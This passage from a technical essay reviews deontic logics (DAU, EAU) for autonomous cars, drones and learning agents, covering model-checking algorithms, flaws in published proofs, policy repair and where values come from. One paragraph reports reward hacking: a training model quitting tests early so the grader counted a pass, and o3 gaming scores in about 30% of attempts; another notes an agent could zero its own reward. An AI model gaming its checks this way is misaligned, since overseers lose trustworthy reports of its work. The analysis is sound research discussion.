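For a discounted sum, the software finds the highest and lowest values with a standard method for Markov decision processes. It finds the best run by assuming that the car controls chance and the other drivers as well as itself. It then reverses the sign of every weight and repeats the calculation to find the worst run.

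The test in step 3 differs slightly from the one in DAU's definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove the algorithm correct by treating one action as better than another when its worst value is at least as good as the other's best. Dominance in DAU instead compares the actions separately for each choice the other agents could make. Suppose roadworks rule out yielding, so the car can only merge hard or stop. Merging hard is better whether the truck holds speed (3 against 2) or eases off (10 against 4), so the car ought to merge hard. But the range of values for merging hard (3 to 10) overlaps with the range for stopping (2 to 4), so the algorithm keeps both actions and fails to detect the obligation.

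Combining all the cars into one automaton solves this only for the group. Each first action is then a joint action by all the cars, so no agents are left outside and comparing whole ranges is correct. To find a single car's obligations, the software would have to compute a separate range for each combination of the other cars' first moves. With five other cars and three moves each, that is 243 ranges for every action.

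The algorithm also makes an error when the value ranges of two actions touch, even with a single agent. Suppose a designer scores every run as 1 if there is no collision and 0 otherwise. Braking guarantees a 1, and driving on might lead to 1 or 0. Braking is never worse and sometimes better, so in DAU the car ought to brake. But the highest value of driving on equals the lowest value of braking, and the algorithm discards an action only if its highest value is below another's lowest. It therefore keeps both actions and reports no duty to brake. The correctness proof uses "at most" where the algorithm uses "below". Software should discard an action if its highest value is at most another's lowest, unless both actions have the same single value.

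Both errors can make the algorithm miss duties, but every duty it finds is real because it never discards an optimal action. Its findings about permissions are less reliable, since a permission in DAU is just the absence of a contrary duty. If the algorithm misses a duty, it may report that a car is free to do something forbidden.

The algorithm's running time is

$$O\big(2\sigma(|T| + c_\lambda + |T|\cdot 2^{|\varphi|})\big)$$

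where |*T*| is the number of states and transitions, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, $c_\lambda$ is the cost of finding the extreme values, and |φ| is the length of the temporal formula inside the obligation. The cost of the formula check grows in proportion to the size of the automaton but doubles with each symbol added to the formula. Since most traffic rules are short, the automaton is more likely to be the bottleneck. If each car has ten states, five cars together have up to 100,000.

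Conditional obligations take more computation to check. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a separate algorithm for them because the small amendment they had thought sufficient in 2020 couldn't find the histories that satisfy the condition. The algorithm follows every course of events until the condition is settled. With three transitions per state and a condition that takes ten steps to settle, it must follow about 59,000 courses of events.

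The software starts the tree at whatever state the engineer asks about and ignores how the car got there. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that ignoring the past doesn't affect the duties if values are discounted sums or long-run averages. The past can matter if a history's value is its lowest weight. Suppose the weights are times to collision and the car has already come within half a second of hitting something. In the full tree, no history can now be worth more than 0.5, so all futures in which the car gets no closer to a collision are tied, and their values no longer favor the safer ones. Starting the tree at the present state gives more sensible duties.

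### Merging onto a highway

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied their software to a controller for automated highways that Alain Girault published in 2004. If every car uses the controller, there are no collisions, and each car either merges and exits as planned or safely abandons the attempt. Because some cars on the road might not use it, the automaton allows a collision from every state except the one in which the car has given up on entering the highway.

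They first checked three statements about the car's mission in ordinary temporal logic: on some history the car gets onto the highway, on some history it reaches the exit within four steps, and on some history it never collides. All three are true, but they are easy to satisfy. For example, a car that crashed on every history but one could still satisfy the third.

The car has no obligation to avoid collisions, because every action leaves open a history on which another driver hits it, and it has no duty to ensure what it can't guarantee. It doesn't even have a duty to avoid a collision at the next step, except in the state where it has abandoned the merge. There the duty holds trivially because nothing can hit the car, as in Mobileye's parking lot example.

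They then tried a conditional obligation: given that there is never a collision, the car ought to ensure that there is never a collision. This sounds like a tautology, but it fails for the same reason as the conditional duty to reach the motorway when a tyre might burst: each action still contains histories with a collision. (Strictly, "never" is outside the scope of their conditional algorithm, which needs conditions that are settled after a fixed number of steps, but the answer follows directly from the definition.)

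Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the drivers as a group, and that a logic that represents agency makes this clear. They are right that no driver can guarantee it alone. But the result is nearly useless as guidance for a car, since neither a reckless car nor a careful one would have a duty to avoid a crash.

A better duty, based on RSS, could require the car to ensure that *if the other drivers stay within the assumed limits*, it doesn't hit the car in front. As with the tyre burst, the condition has to be inside the duty. Mobileye's proof shows that a car can guarantee this, so "ought implies can" no longer rules the duty out. The designer would still have to choose values under which every optimal action guarantees it, and the automaton would need enough detail about speeds and distances to represent the limits. Another option is a duty to keep the probability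 of a collision below some threshold, but this requires EAU.

To study the effect of the weights, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the model. The car can now merge "civilly", which commits it to yielding to later traffic, or "uncivilly", which leaves it free not to yield. They also assumed that the other driver usually avoids crashes, so that a collision happens only if the car doesn't yield and the other driver is determined to be aggressive. At the state just before that possible collision, the answers were:

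| | Original model | Modified, yielding weighted heavily | Modified, weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| May drive assertively | Yes | No | Yes |
| May drive aggressively | No | No | Yes |

"Assertively" here means not deliberately waiting for the right of way, and "aggressively" means deliberately going without it. In the original model, the permission to drive assertively holds trivially, whatever the weights are. The car waits for the right of way on every history from this state, and an agent can't *deliberately* ensure something that will happen anyway, so the car counts as not deliberately waiting.

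In the modified model, a heavy weight on yielding makes yielding the only optimal action, and the car has a duty to avoid a collision. When other weights make not yielding optimal, the car no longer has this duty and may drive aggressively. Under both sets of weights, the car is either permitted to drive both assertively and aggressively or permitted to do neither. The model therefore never separates assertive from aggressive driving, which the sixth rule was meant to do.

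The weights also affect an ambulance that may need to leave the highway early. It has permission to reach the exit within four steps in the original model, but in the modified one, weights that favour civil cruising can remove its permission to leave promptly, even when the exit is within reach. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this an ethically difficult position because insisting on defensive driving stops the ambulance from doing its job.

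They compare the whole process to reward shaping in reinforcement learning, where designers adjust rewards until the agent behaves as intended, and they would like future software to adjust the weights automatically until a car has the right obligations. But somebody has to know in advance which obligations are right. In the modified model, the car ought to avoid the next collision because its designers gave yielding a high score, so the duty doesn't independently confirm that the design is safe. The checker is more useful for finding side effects. The designers probably didn't mean to trap the ambulance, and they could easily have missed the problem if they had looked only at the numbers.

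### Proving obligations from other obligations

A theorem prover works out what follows from a list of trusted statements, so it doesn't need a finished model with all its weights, as a model checker does. The 2005 system by Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello proves theorems in Murakami's simplified version of DAU, using the step-by-step rules of natural deduction. Given that a car ought not to enter a junction, and that turning left means entering it, such a system can derive that the car ought not to turn left.

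Murakami showed that her version is decidable, so in principle a program can always determine whether a formula is a law of the logic. But her version leaves out time, so it can't express "never collides", "waits until it has the right of way", or most of the RSS formulas. The prover also can't determine whether a particular car has the duties on the trusted list, because it doesn't use the car's values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect deployed systems to use both tools, with a theorem prover perhaps tracking which obligations still apply as the situation changes.

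The 2021 survey by Shea-Blymyer, whose claim of undecidability for two or more agents was too pessimistic, also states that such logics have no finite set of axioms. Both claims come from Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, whose negative results concern groups:

| What the language describes | Is there a model that makes a given formula true? |
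|---|---|
| One agent | Decidable (NP-complete) |
| Two or more agents, acting individually | Decidable (NEXPTIME-complete) |
| Three or more agents, including what groups see to | Undecidable |

NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case, but a proposed solution is quick to check. NEXPTIME-complete problems are much harder, because even writing down a solution may take exponentially long, though an algorithm can still answer every case. The survey attributes NEXPTIME-completeness to the one-agent case, but it applies only with two or more agents, as Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard had shown in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007). Ming Xu also gave a finite set of axioms for the logic of individual agents. The main axiom is independence, which means that if each agent can see to something, then on some history they all do so at once.

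To see why groups make such a difference, we can picture the possible outcomes for three agents as points in a block, with each agent's choice fixing one coordinate. "Everyone except agent 1 sees to it that A" means that A is true at every point on a line parallel to agent 1's axis. With three agents, individual operators can't describe these lines. A logic that can describe lines along three axes was already known to be undecidable, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber translated it into group stit. With only two agents, "everyone except agent 1" is agent 2, so the individual operators can describe both kinds of line, and the logic of two axes is decidable.

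*Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) presents proof systems for reasoning about several individual agents, without time, and uses them to prove decidability. Its language can describe what agents do but not their obligations.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's formalisation of Rule 3 does mention a group, since all the drivers together ought to give somebody the right of way. This may not cause undecidability, because Herzig and Schwarzentruber conjecture that undecidability needs at least three groups that overlap in a sufficiently complicated way. If they are right, engineers could describe what each car sees to and what all the cars together see to without losing decidability, and would have to worry only about rules for groups such as convoys that share some members.

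## Making learning agents meet obligations

The highway controller's designers chose its states and weights, so they could at least read them. A reinforcement learning agent learns its behaviour from a reward function over many trials, and possibly no one knows which duties that reward implies. Researchers have used EAU to find these duties, to repair policies that violate a required duty, and to search for the best policy that meets a required duty.

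### Reading duties off a reward

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022) argue that designers and other drivers need a readable account of a machine's norms, because the numbers in its reward are too opaque to reveal those norms. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned to endanger others whenever this makes its passengers a little safer.

Their software checks one possible duty at a time, much as their DAU checker does. Given an MDP and a PCTL formula A, it finds the optimal first actions by value iteration, a standard way to compute an MDP's best policy. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then tests whether each of these actions guarantees A.

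The designer still has to think of the right A. A list of every duty up to even a small length can contain more than 100,000 formulas, most of them trivial. For example, one randomly generated duty concerned the chance of staying on a certain square until falling off a cliff, but that square was a wall the agent could never enter.

To find duties that a person would find interesting, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a function's best input in few evaluations. Here the function is the person's interest in a formula, scored from 0 to 100. The person scores ten random duties, and a statistical model learns to predict the scores from the text of the formulas. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines formulas to find promising ones, PRISM rejects any that aren't duties of the agent, and the person scores the best of the rest. After twenty rounds, the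 software produces ten final formulas.

Four computer science graduate students tried this on a small grid with a cliff along one side. The agent moves in the intended direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. Each student scored the ten final formulas mixed with ten new random ones. The final formulas averaged 66 points and the random ones 13. Of the students' 20 favourites (five each), 19 came from the search.

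Random formulas are a weak baseline, though. Most of them scored zero, and one student gave all ten the same score. A filter that removed trivial duties might have done nearly as well, and nobody compared the search with duties the students could have written themselves. The statistical model's predictions correlated well with the students' scores overall (0.77), but hardly at all among the final formulas (0.16). The model could tell dull formulas from interesting ones, but couldn't rank the interesting ones. The pilot measured only interest, so it doesn't show whether the tool helps anyone find a fault.

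One of the search's successes was this duty:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \neg P_{\leq 0.6}[\Diamond\,\mathit{goal}]]$$

It looks like a duty to reach the goal, but a single good later policy is enough to satisfy it, as with "not at most 0.75" for the drone. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the agent meets this duty whatever its first move is.

The search also found a duty to reach square 15 with probability at least 0.6. Square 15 is next to the start, on the side away from the cliff, and a move towards it succeeds immediately 70% of the time. The formula therefore shows that the agent's best first move is away from the cliff. A bound of "at least 0.7" would also have been true and more informative to the student, but the search had trouble learning to favor tighter bounds.

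Value iteration needs the complete MDP, including its rewards, although the students had to imagine that they were evaluating a black box. It computes what a perfectly trained agent would do. The duties therefore describe the reward, and an agent that has learned imperfectly may behave differently. The duties can still help someone debug the reward. For instance, the designer of a nurse robot might discover that the robot ought to help patients but also, some of the time, to speed away afterwards.

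The dangerous car would be harder to detect, because its problem is that it is permitted to endanger others, and the search returns only duties. A designer would have to check whether the car has a duty not to endanger others and find that it does not.

### Checking whole policies

The 2024 work uses the strategic ought, which concerns the agent's whole policy. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which every event has a single probability.

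Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024), in *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, timed the checker on cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole. Their model has 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. They checked 20 formulas and give times for seven, which took 21 to 25 seconds each on a laptop with an old processor. They don't report which of the seven were duties, and none of the formulas has ethical content, so the test only measures speed. The speed is good, since at that rate a designer could check a hundred duties in under an hour.

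A model like this is built from recorded experience. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes such models as accurate abstractions of neural policies, but the checker confirms duties only in the abstraction. If a dangerous situation never occurred in the recordings, it may be missing from the model, and the checker can't test for it.

When several policies are equally good, checking one of them isn't enough, because the agent has a strategic duty only if every optimal policy complies. The designer can keep all the tied actions in the model and compute the lowest probability of compliance that any combination of them gives. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses the same worst-case test for "permissive strategies", which allow several actions in a state.

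### Repairing the drone's policy

In the example of the drone with the biohazardous cargo, the policy that is best for the mission fails the check because it doesn't avoid the playground with the required probability of 0.75. The safer route is almost twice as long, even when nothing goes wrong.

Abbas and colleagues repair the policy gradually. They treat it as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The expected utility *V* and the probability of compliance *f* both depend on these probabilities, and the gradient of each describes how it would change if the probabilities shifted slightly. They compare two methods of using the gradients, both starting from the policy that is best for the mission. The first follows the average of the two gradients at every update. The second alternates between them, following the gradient of *f* until the drone complies and then the gradient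 of *V*.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the mission alone | Below 0.75 | 142 |
| Averaged gradients | Almost 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating gradients | Around 0.75 | Almost 120 |

Averaging goes wrong because it doesn't use the threshold. Here it made the drone much more careful than the designer had asked, and the drone lost more than 32 points. In another environment it could just as easily fall short of 0.75. Alternating loses about 22 points and needs only one gradient per update instead of two.

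With alternation, however, the probability keeps oscillating around the threshold, so it may be slightly too low after the last update. A designer can guard against this by keeping the best policy that passed the check or by aiming slightly above 0.75. Learning in small steps can also get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would comply.

Each gradient took about 0.3 seconds to compute, and the drone needed roughly 300 updates, or about 90 seconds in all. Abbas and colleagues infer that an agent could adapt to new obligations while in use, though they want more experiments first. The delay is fine for a drone on the ground, but one that learns in mid-air about a school on its route would need somewhere safe to wait. The gridworlds in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* are also toy environments, and gradients for a larger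 model, such as the 50,000-state cartpole, could take far longer.

Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and add a shield, a filter that blocks actions too likely to break a safety rule, much as the normative supervisor did for Pac-Man. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers shields whose safety rules are PCTL formulas, so the drone's requirement could be used directly as a safety rule.

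The drone's duties then depend on whether the model includes the shield. If the shield blocks every route near the playground, all the drone's remaining policies avoid it, and the checker reports a duty to stay away. Without the shield, the shortest route still earns the most reward, and the duty disappears. A designer should check the model with the shield to see whether the whole system complies, and without it to see what a reward-maximising drone would do if the shield failed or somebody removed it.

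### When the drone has already gone wrong

Abbas and colleagues also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. If the drone ought to reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7, but moves north, then it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6. They forced the drone to move north and found that it had the second duty in the resulting state.

This works like the apology for the missed visit. The wrong choice is in the past, so the second duty is an ordinary strategic duty at the new state. The method doesn't cover cases like the cottage fence, where breaking the first rule and obeying the second happen at the same time. EAU would need a conditional obligation like DAU's for those cases, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022) left to future work.

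Probability thresholds also make violations hard to recognise. A drone that enters the playground hasn't necessarily violated its duty, since a policy that meets the 0.75 threshold may still take it there on one flight in four. If the school needs a warning whenever this happens, the designer should make any entry trigger the duty to warn, because a duty triggered only by a proven violation might never apply.

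### Searching among compliant policies

Alternating gradients can pass through many policies that don't comply. Makarova and Abbas start with one that does and change one action at a time, trying to keep the policy compliant throughout. Their algorithm handles requirements of the form "with probability at least λ, Φ stays true until Ψ", such as avoiding hazards until the robot reaches its goal:

1. Find the policy that is most likely to satisfy the requirement. If even this policy falls below λ, no policy complies.
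2. For every state *s′*, compute $x_{s'}$, the probability of satisfying the requirement from there under the current policy.
3. Pick a state *s*. For each action *a* available there, compute

$$Y(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, x_{s'}$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to *s′*. Keep the actions for which this is at least λ.

4. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest expected utility, and switch to it if that improves on the current policy.
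5. Repeat for the other states until a full pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the result always complies and is a local optimum, meaning no single permitted switch would improve it.

As published, the algorithm can break the requirement. Suppose a robot has to cross two rooms with probability at least 0.85. In each room it can walk, which always works, or run, which lands it in a pit 10% of the time, and the reward favours running. The initial policy is to walk through both rooms. Running through the first would give a 0.9 chance of crossing both, since the robot would still walk through the second, so the algorithm switches to running there. Measured from the second room, the chance of success when running is also 0.9, so the algorithm switches there too. The probability of crossing both rooms is now 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, below the required 0.85. The algorithm won't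 undo either switch, because walking would lower the utility.

Step 3 mistakenly tests the probability at the state whose action is changing, while the requirement applies at the start. The proof assumes that passing this test ensures that the requirement is met. This can be fixed by recomputing the probability at the start after each proposed switch and rejecting the switch if that probability falls below λ. Every intermediate policy then complies, each switch improves utility, and the number of policies is finite, so the rest of the argument works.

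Testing at the start also removes an unnecessary restriction. In one of the paper's experiments, a robot has to reach a target with probability at least 0.3. The best policy reaches it half the time, although it includes states from which the robot never gets there. Such a policy meets the requirement, but a test at every state can rule it out.

Even the repaired version can get stuck on a worse policy. Suppose running gains 1 point in the first room and 5 in the second, and the limit of 0.85 allows the robot to run in only one room. If the algorithm considers the first room first, it chooses to run there, and running in the second room as well would then break the limit. To get the 5 points, it would first have to give up running in the first room, which loses a point. Policy improvement without a constraint doesn't have this problem.

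To escape such traps, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm explore by picking a permitted action at random with probability ε, even if that action is worse. In one successful run, utility fell from 149.71 to 149.53 before a later switch raised it to 168.42, the best possible value.

The tests used two tiny models. On the four-state model, the algorithm found the best policy without exploring. The harder, six-state model represents a robot on a grid with a hazard. When the robot had to reach the target with probability at least 0.3, the version without exploration stopped at a utility of 26.03, about a third of the best possible 78.71. When the robot had to reach a goal without meeting the hazard, with probability at least 0.85, exploration helped only some of the time. At the best setting, ε = 0.4, 42 of 100 runs found the global optimum.

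A 42% success rate is less bad than it sounds for such a small model. The timed runs took less than a sixth of a second, so a designer can repeat them and keep the best compliant result. If each run independently has a 42% chance of success, at least one of ten runs will find the optimum more than 99% of the time. But on a model this small, Makarova and Abbas could also find the optimum by checking every possible policy, which quickly becomes impossible as models grow. No test has shown how often the algorithm succeeds on models too large to check that way, where it is needed.

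The algorithm also considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state, but the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise. Suppose the drone's short route is worth 140 and avoids the playground 60% of the time, while its long route is worth 110 and avoids it 90% of the time. To meet the threshold of 0.75, a drone that has to choose one route must take the long one. If it tossed a coin before each flight, it would meet the threshold exactly and average 125. The gradient method can find such mixtures because it adjusts probabilities. However, parents might reasonably object to a drone that takes the riskier route on half its flights, and the restriction to one route would then be an advantage.

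### What the deontic logic adds

Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that their theorem and its proof don't use the stit part of EAU. Once the designer has chosen a formula, the algorithm works only with a limit on a probability, and it would work the same way if nobody had called that limit an obligation. Other engineers have studied the same kind of problem without deontic logic. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017), for example, uses an even richer language for the constraints.

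The closest standard tool is the constrained MDP, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping others within limits. Makarova and Abbas say their approach differs because its constraint is logical rather than numeric. For the formulas their algorithm handles directly, the difference is small, because if the agent gets one extra point whenever a run satisfies the formula, the expected number of extra points equals the probability of satisfying it. The logical form is more useful for complicated formulas, such as those with one probability requirement inside another, which are harder to turn into points.

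A constraint does have an advantage over adjusting the reward. Suppose the designer of the drone with two routes subtracts a penalty each time the drone enters the playground. If the penalty is below 100 points, the drone always takes the short route, and if it is above 100, it always takes the long one. No penalty makes the drone prefer the coin toss to both. Makarova and Abbas add that engineers often derive a constraint's threshold from the failure rates of components. But a constrained MDP has these advantages too.

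A more serious problem is that the drone's requirement isn't an obligation under EAU's definition. In EAU, an agent ought to ensure what every optimal policy guarantees. The best policy for the mission enters the playground more than a quarter of the time. If it is the only optimal policy, the drone has a strategic duty to ensure that it enters that often. A drone repaired to stay away would then violate the duty derived from the mission reward.

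Makarova and Abbas deal with this by assuming a second, unstated reward that represents ethics. They treat the requirement as an obligation derived from that reward, and a policy that satisfies it as ethically optimal. But EAU supports only the reverse inference, that an optimal policy fulfils every obligation. A policy can fulfil one obligation and still be far from optimal.

With a probability threshold, no value function can close this gap once randomised policies are allowed. If a value function made every compliant policy optimal, the long route and the coin toss would have the same expected value, since both comply. The coin toss's value is the average of the two routes' values, so the short route would also be optimal, although it doesn't comply. If the value function simply rewarded avoiding the playground, the optimal policy would be to avoid it as often as possible, and the figure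 of 0.75 would have no effect.

The logic contributes more in the 2022 and 2024 tools, where "ought" restricts the check to optimal policies and the designer learns something new from the result. The same claim can be made without a deontic operator ("every optimal policy satisfies A"), but the operator makes it easier to combine such claims. A designer can write that the drone has a duty and isn't fulfilling it, or that one duty begins when the drone breaks another. Temporal logic couldn't express such things about the car at the stop sign, and policy synthesis doesn't need them, because a successful search returns a policy that complies.

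*From Actions to Obligations* (2026) derives obligations from expected moral value, which it keeps separate from an agent's personal utility. It gives axioms for the resulting logic but no method for training agents. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a rival approach that uses multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from several rewards at once. This approach builds on the restraining bolts that penalise each kind of norm violation, and it starts from explicit norms instead of deriving them from values.

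### The scale so far

| Task | Largest reported test |
|---|---|
| Finding interesting duties | A grid of about 20 squares, with four students |
| Checking a strategic duty | 50,000 states |
| Repairing a policy | Toy gridworlds |
| Searching among compliant policies | Six states |

Checking is far ahead of the other tasks because PRISM and similar tools have been developed for decades, and EAU can use them unchanged. The other tasks require many successive checks or gradient computations. In all four, other agents are part of a fixed environment, so none of the tests covers drivers who respond to the machine.

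As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct extension of the 2025 algorithm or applied EAU to an agent that runs on a language model. The nearest work is probably *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, which checks plans based on a language model against the same kind of probability threshold but doesn't use deontic logic.

Part of EAU could carry over to language models. If a task has few enough states, an engineer can describe each one to the model, record the action it chooses, and obtain a Markov chain. PRISM could then test whether the agent meets a required threshold. But deriving the agent's own duties requires a reward for every state, and a language model doesn't come with one. The engineer would have to write the rewards, and the duties would follow from them regardless of what the model had learned.

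## Where the values come from

An engineer who writes the rewards for a language model also determines its duties, as does one who writes them for the cars, drones and robots in the earlier examples. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas nevertheless stated in 2022 that neither DAU nor EAU commits anyone to a particular ethical theory. They explained that "utilitarian" in the names refers only to using utilities to evaluate histories.

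The logics do leave open what counts as good. But Horty was explicit, as Bartha notes, that his own theory is broadly utilitarian, and the structure of both logics fits that description. Both assign value to complete histories, evaluate an act only by the histories it leaves open, and use one scale of value for every agent. These features rule out some moral views, whatever numbers the designer assigns to the histories. For example, EAU cannot represent a heroic rescue as better than what duty requires, because the better act becomes the duty.

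### Describing a reward and correcting it

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who receives only a reward. What the reward conveys to Bob can differ from what Alice wants. She can see what it conveys from the duties that EAU derives from it. If she finds that her drone ought to fly over the playground, she knows that she wrote a bad reward. But she is judging the reward by the task she has in mind, which the logic doesn't contain.

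Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that an agent that can change its own reward gives itself new objectives and obligations. Taken literally, this means that the agent can set all its rewards to zero, which makes all its actions optimal and releases it from every duty it could break. To keep those duties in force, a designer has to derive them from a copy of the original reward that the agent cannot edit.

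Trained agents do exploit flawed rewards. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training on programming tasks had learned to quit the test program before the tests ran, which the grader counted as a pass. That June the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 model had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such trick matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. If the score is the reward, EAU classes all of these exploits as dutiful.

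The alternative is to impose norms that are separate from the reward. Makarova and Abbas describe a home care robot that has to remind someone to take their medication, help them shower and make breakfast. Its reward favours speed. But on most days breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. They think a reward for speed is simple to write but a reward that balances all of this is easy to get wrong, so they state the norms as a separate constraint. The norms can then correct the reward, but they need another source, because the reward for speed doesn't imply them.

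### A circle

Makarova and Abbas respond with the second, unstated reward described in the previous section, which they call deontic. The robot then has a two-level problem, in which it must find the policy that best serves the mission among those that maximise the deontic reward.

Makarova and Abbas consider the case where no step-by-step reward expresses the norms about breakfast. Someone then has to assign values to whole histories, and needs a criterion for deciding which histories get high values. The obvious criterion is a formula that picks out the histories on which breakfast follows the shower and the other norms are met. But that formula is the obligation itself, so the values are derived from the obligation they were supposed to generate. Makarova and Abbas concede that a deontic utility then seems superfluous, which goes against the basic premise of these logics, and they leave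 the problem unresolved.

How much this matters depends on the norm. One test is whether someone who had never heard of the norm could have assigned the numbers. The numbers for collisions pass this test because a hospital can rank injuries without knowing any traffic rules, so deriving a duty to brake from that ranking is informative. For the norm that breakfast comes after the shower, a designer can measure little except compliance. The designer could measure how annoyed the person gets, but then the norm is only as strong as the annoyance. The heavy weight on yielding in the modified highway controller also fails the test.

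A designer could also accept the circularity, choose values that reproduce the duties everyone agrees on, and use them to derive duties in new situations. This is reasonable, but very different values can fit the agreed cases. In the stop sign example, valuing a collision at 0 or at minus a million gives the same duty when the cyclist is likely to cross, but opposite duties when the chance of crossing is 1%.

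### Goals that no reward expresses

The *reward hypothesis* is the assumption that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed this way with a *Markov* reward, which depends on the agent's current step and not on what it did before. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies comply, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others. Makarova and Abbas point out that two members of Abel's team had argued in 2016 for treating ethical dilemmas as ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

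A smaller case, with the structure of another of their examples, shows what goes wrong. A robot walks back and forth between two fire doors and has a fixed rule for each, "open" or "shut". Its owner wants exactly one door left open and doesn't mind which. If the state records only which door the robot is at, the value of a policy is the sum of what it earns at each door. Therefore

$$V(\text{open, shut}) + V(\text{shut, open}) = V(\text{open, open}) + V(\text{shut, shut})$$

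Suppose both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, *V*\*. The left side is then 2*V*\*. Neither value on the right can exceed *V*\*, so both must equal *V*\*, and leaving both doors open is also optimal.

A reward can still give the robot a duty to leave exactly one door open, but only by removing the intended freedom to choose which one. If the designer makes "door 1 open, door 2 shut" the only optimal policy, the robot also has a duty to open door 1, which nobody wanted.

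Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward for a task or shows that none exists. It requires every acceptable policy to score higher than the unacceptable policies that differ from it by one action, and solves the resulting inequalities. However, the designer has to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a manufacturer that ships the same software to every city may not be able to use one reward for all of them.

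The usual solution is to give the agent a memory. If the state also records whether the other door is open, the designer can penalize having both doors open or both shut. On the grid, the state can record the agent's last direction, which splits each square into up to five states. DAU and EAU don't need this memory in principle, because they let a designer assign values to whole histories directly, but the software that finds optimal policies does need it. Makarova and Abbas add that some goals might require unlimited memory.

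They also report impossibility results for goals in linear temporal logic, and suspect that these extend to PCTL, the language of their own constraints. The suspicion is correct for their two-level picture, which needs a reward under which the compliant policies are exactly the optimal ones. The example of the drone's two routes showed that no such reward exists when the constraint is a probability threshold and the drone may randomise.

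### Obligations without numbers

van Berkel and Lyon leave out the values altogether. Their models simply mark one or more of each agent's actions at each moment as ideal, and the agent ought to ensure whatever all its ideal actions guarantee. Every agent always has at least one ideal action, so ought still implies can.

This logic has been proved to have the same laws as a version with utilities and Horty's dominance rule. The proof turns the marks into numbers. The simplest way is to give 1 to the outcomes in which every agent takes an ideal action and 0 to the rest. On the slip road, suppose the ideal actions are yielding for the car and holding speed for the truck. That combination gets 1 and the other five get 0, so yielding dominates both merging hard and stopping.

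The method works just as well for absurd duties. If the modeller marks "merge hard" as the car's ideal action, some value function makes merging hard obligatory. Finding a value function that yields a duty is therefore no evidence for that duty. A designer has to defend the value function on other grounds or defend the duty directly.

van Berkel and Lyon hold that moral problems usually resist quantification, and for such problems their logic is more honest than made-up numbers. The price is that somebody has to mark the ideal actions at every moment, which is the hand labour that values were meant to replace. The marks also don't rank the remaining actions. If having no fence is ideal, they don't show whether a white fence is better than an unpainted one. A car that is going to hit something needs exactly that kind of ranking.

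### Outcomes that resist comparison

Assigning each history a single number makes any two histories comparable. Suppose a care robot can monitor a resident at night with a camera or with pressure sensors in the floor. The camera detects more falls, but the sensors protect privacy. Many people would say that neither is better, and would still say so if the camera became a euro cheaper. But if the two options are represented by equal numbers, saving a euro makes the camera better, and the robot then has a duty to use it.

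DAU can use Bartha's alternative, an ordering that leaves some histories unranked, without any other change, because its definitions rely only on "at least as good as". EAU needs numbers to average, but a designer can give it a range of weights instead of one:

| Option | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 9 | 3 |
| Floor sensors | 6 | 8 |
| No monitoring | 2 | 7 |

If safety gets half the weight, the sensors are best (7 against 6 for the camera). If safety gets three quarters, the camera is best (7.5 against 6.5 for the sensors). Leaving the resident unmonitored is never best. A robot that accepts only duties that hold across the whole range of weights therefore ought to monitor the resident, but it may choose how. A price difference of one euro would not change this.

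When options are unranked, a series of permissible choices can leave the resident with something strictly worse. The robot is permitted to replace the sensors with a camera, and a year later to replace the camera with sensors slightly worse than the original ones. A strategic obligation rules out this two-swap plan at the start, since keeping the original sensors is better. But DAU recomputes duties from the present, and by the second year the original sensors are no longer an option, so the robot has to remember which plan it was following to avoid this outcome.

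### Whose values

For a single car, Bartha's objection to a shared scale is less serious than it seems. The car's duties depend on other drivers' possible actions, not their preferences, so its designer can treat the values as set by a regulator and ignore what anyone prefers.

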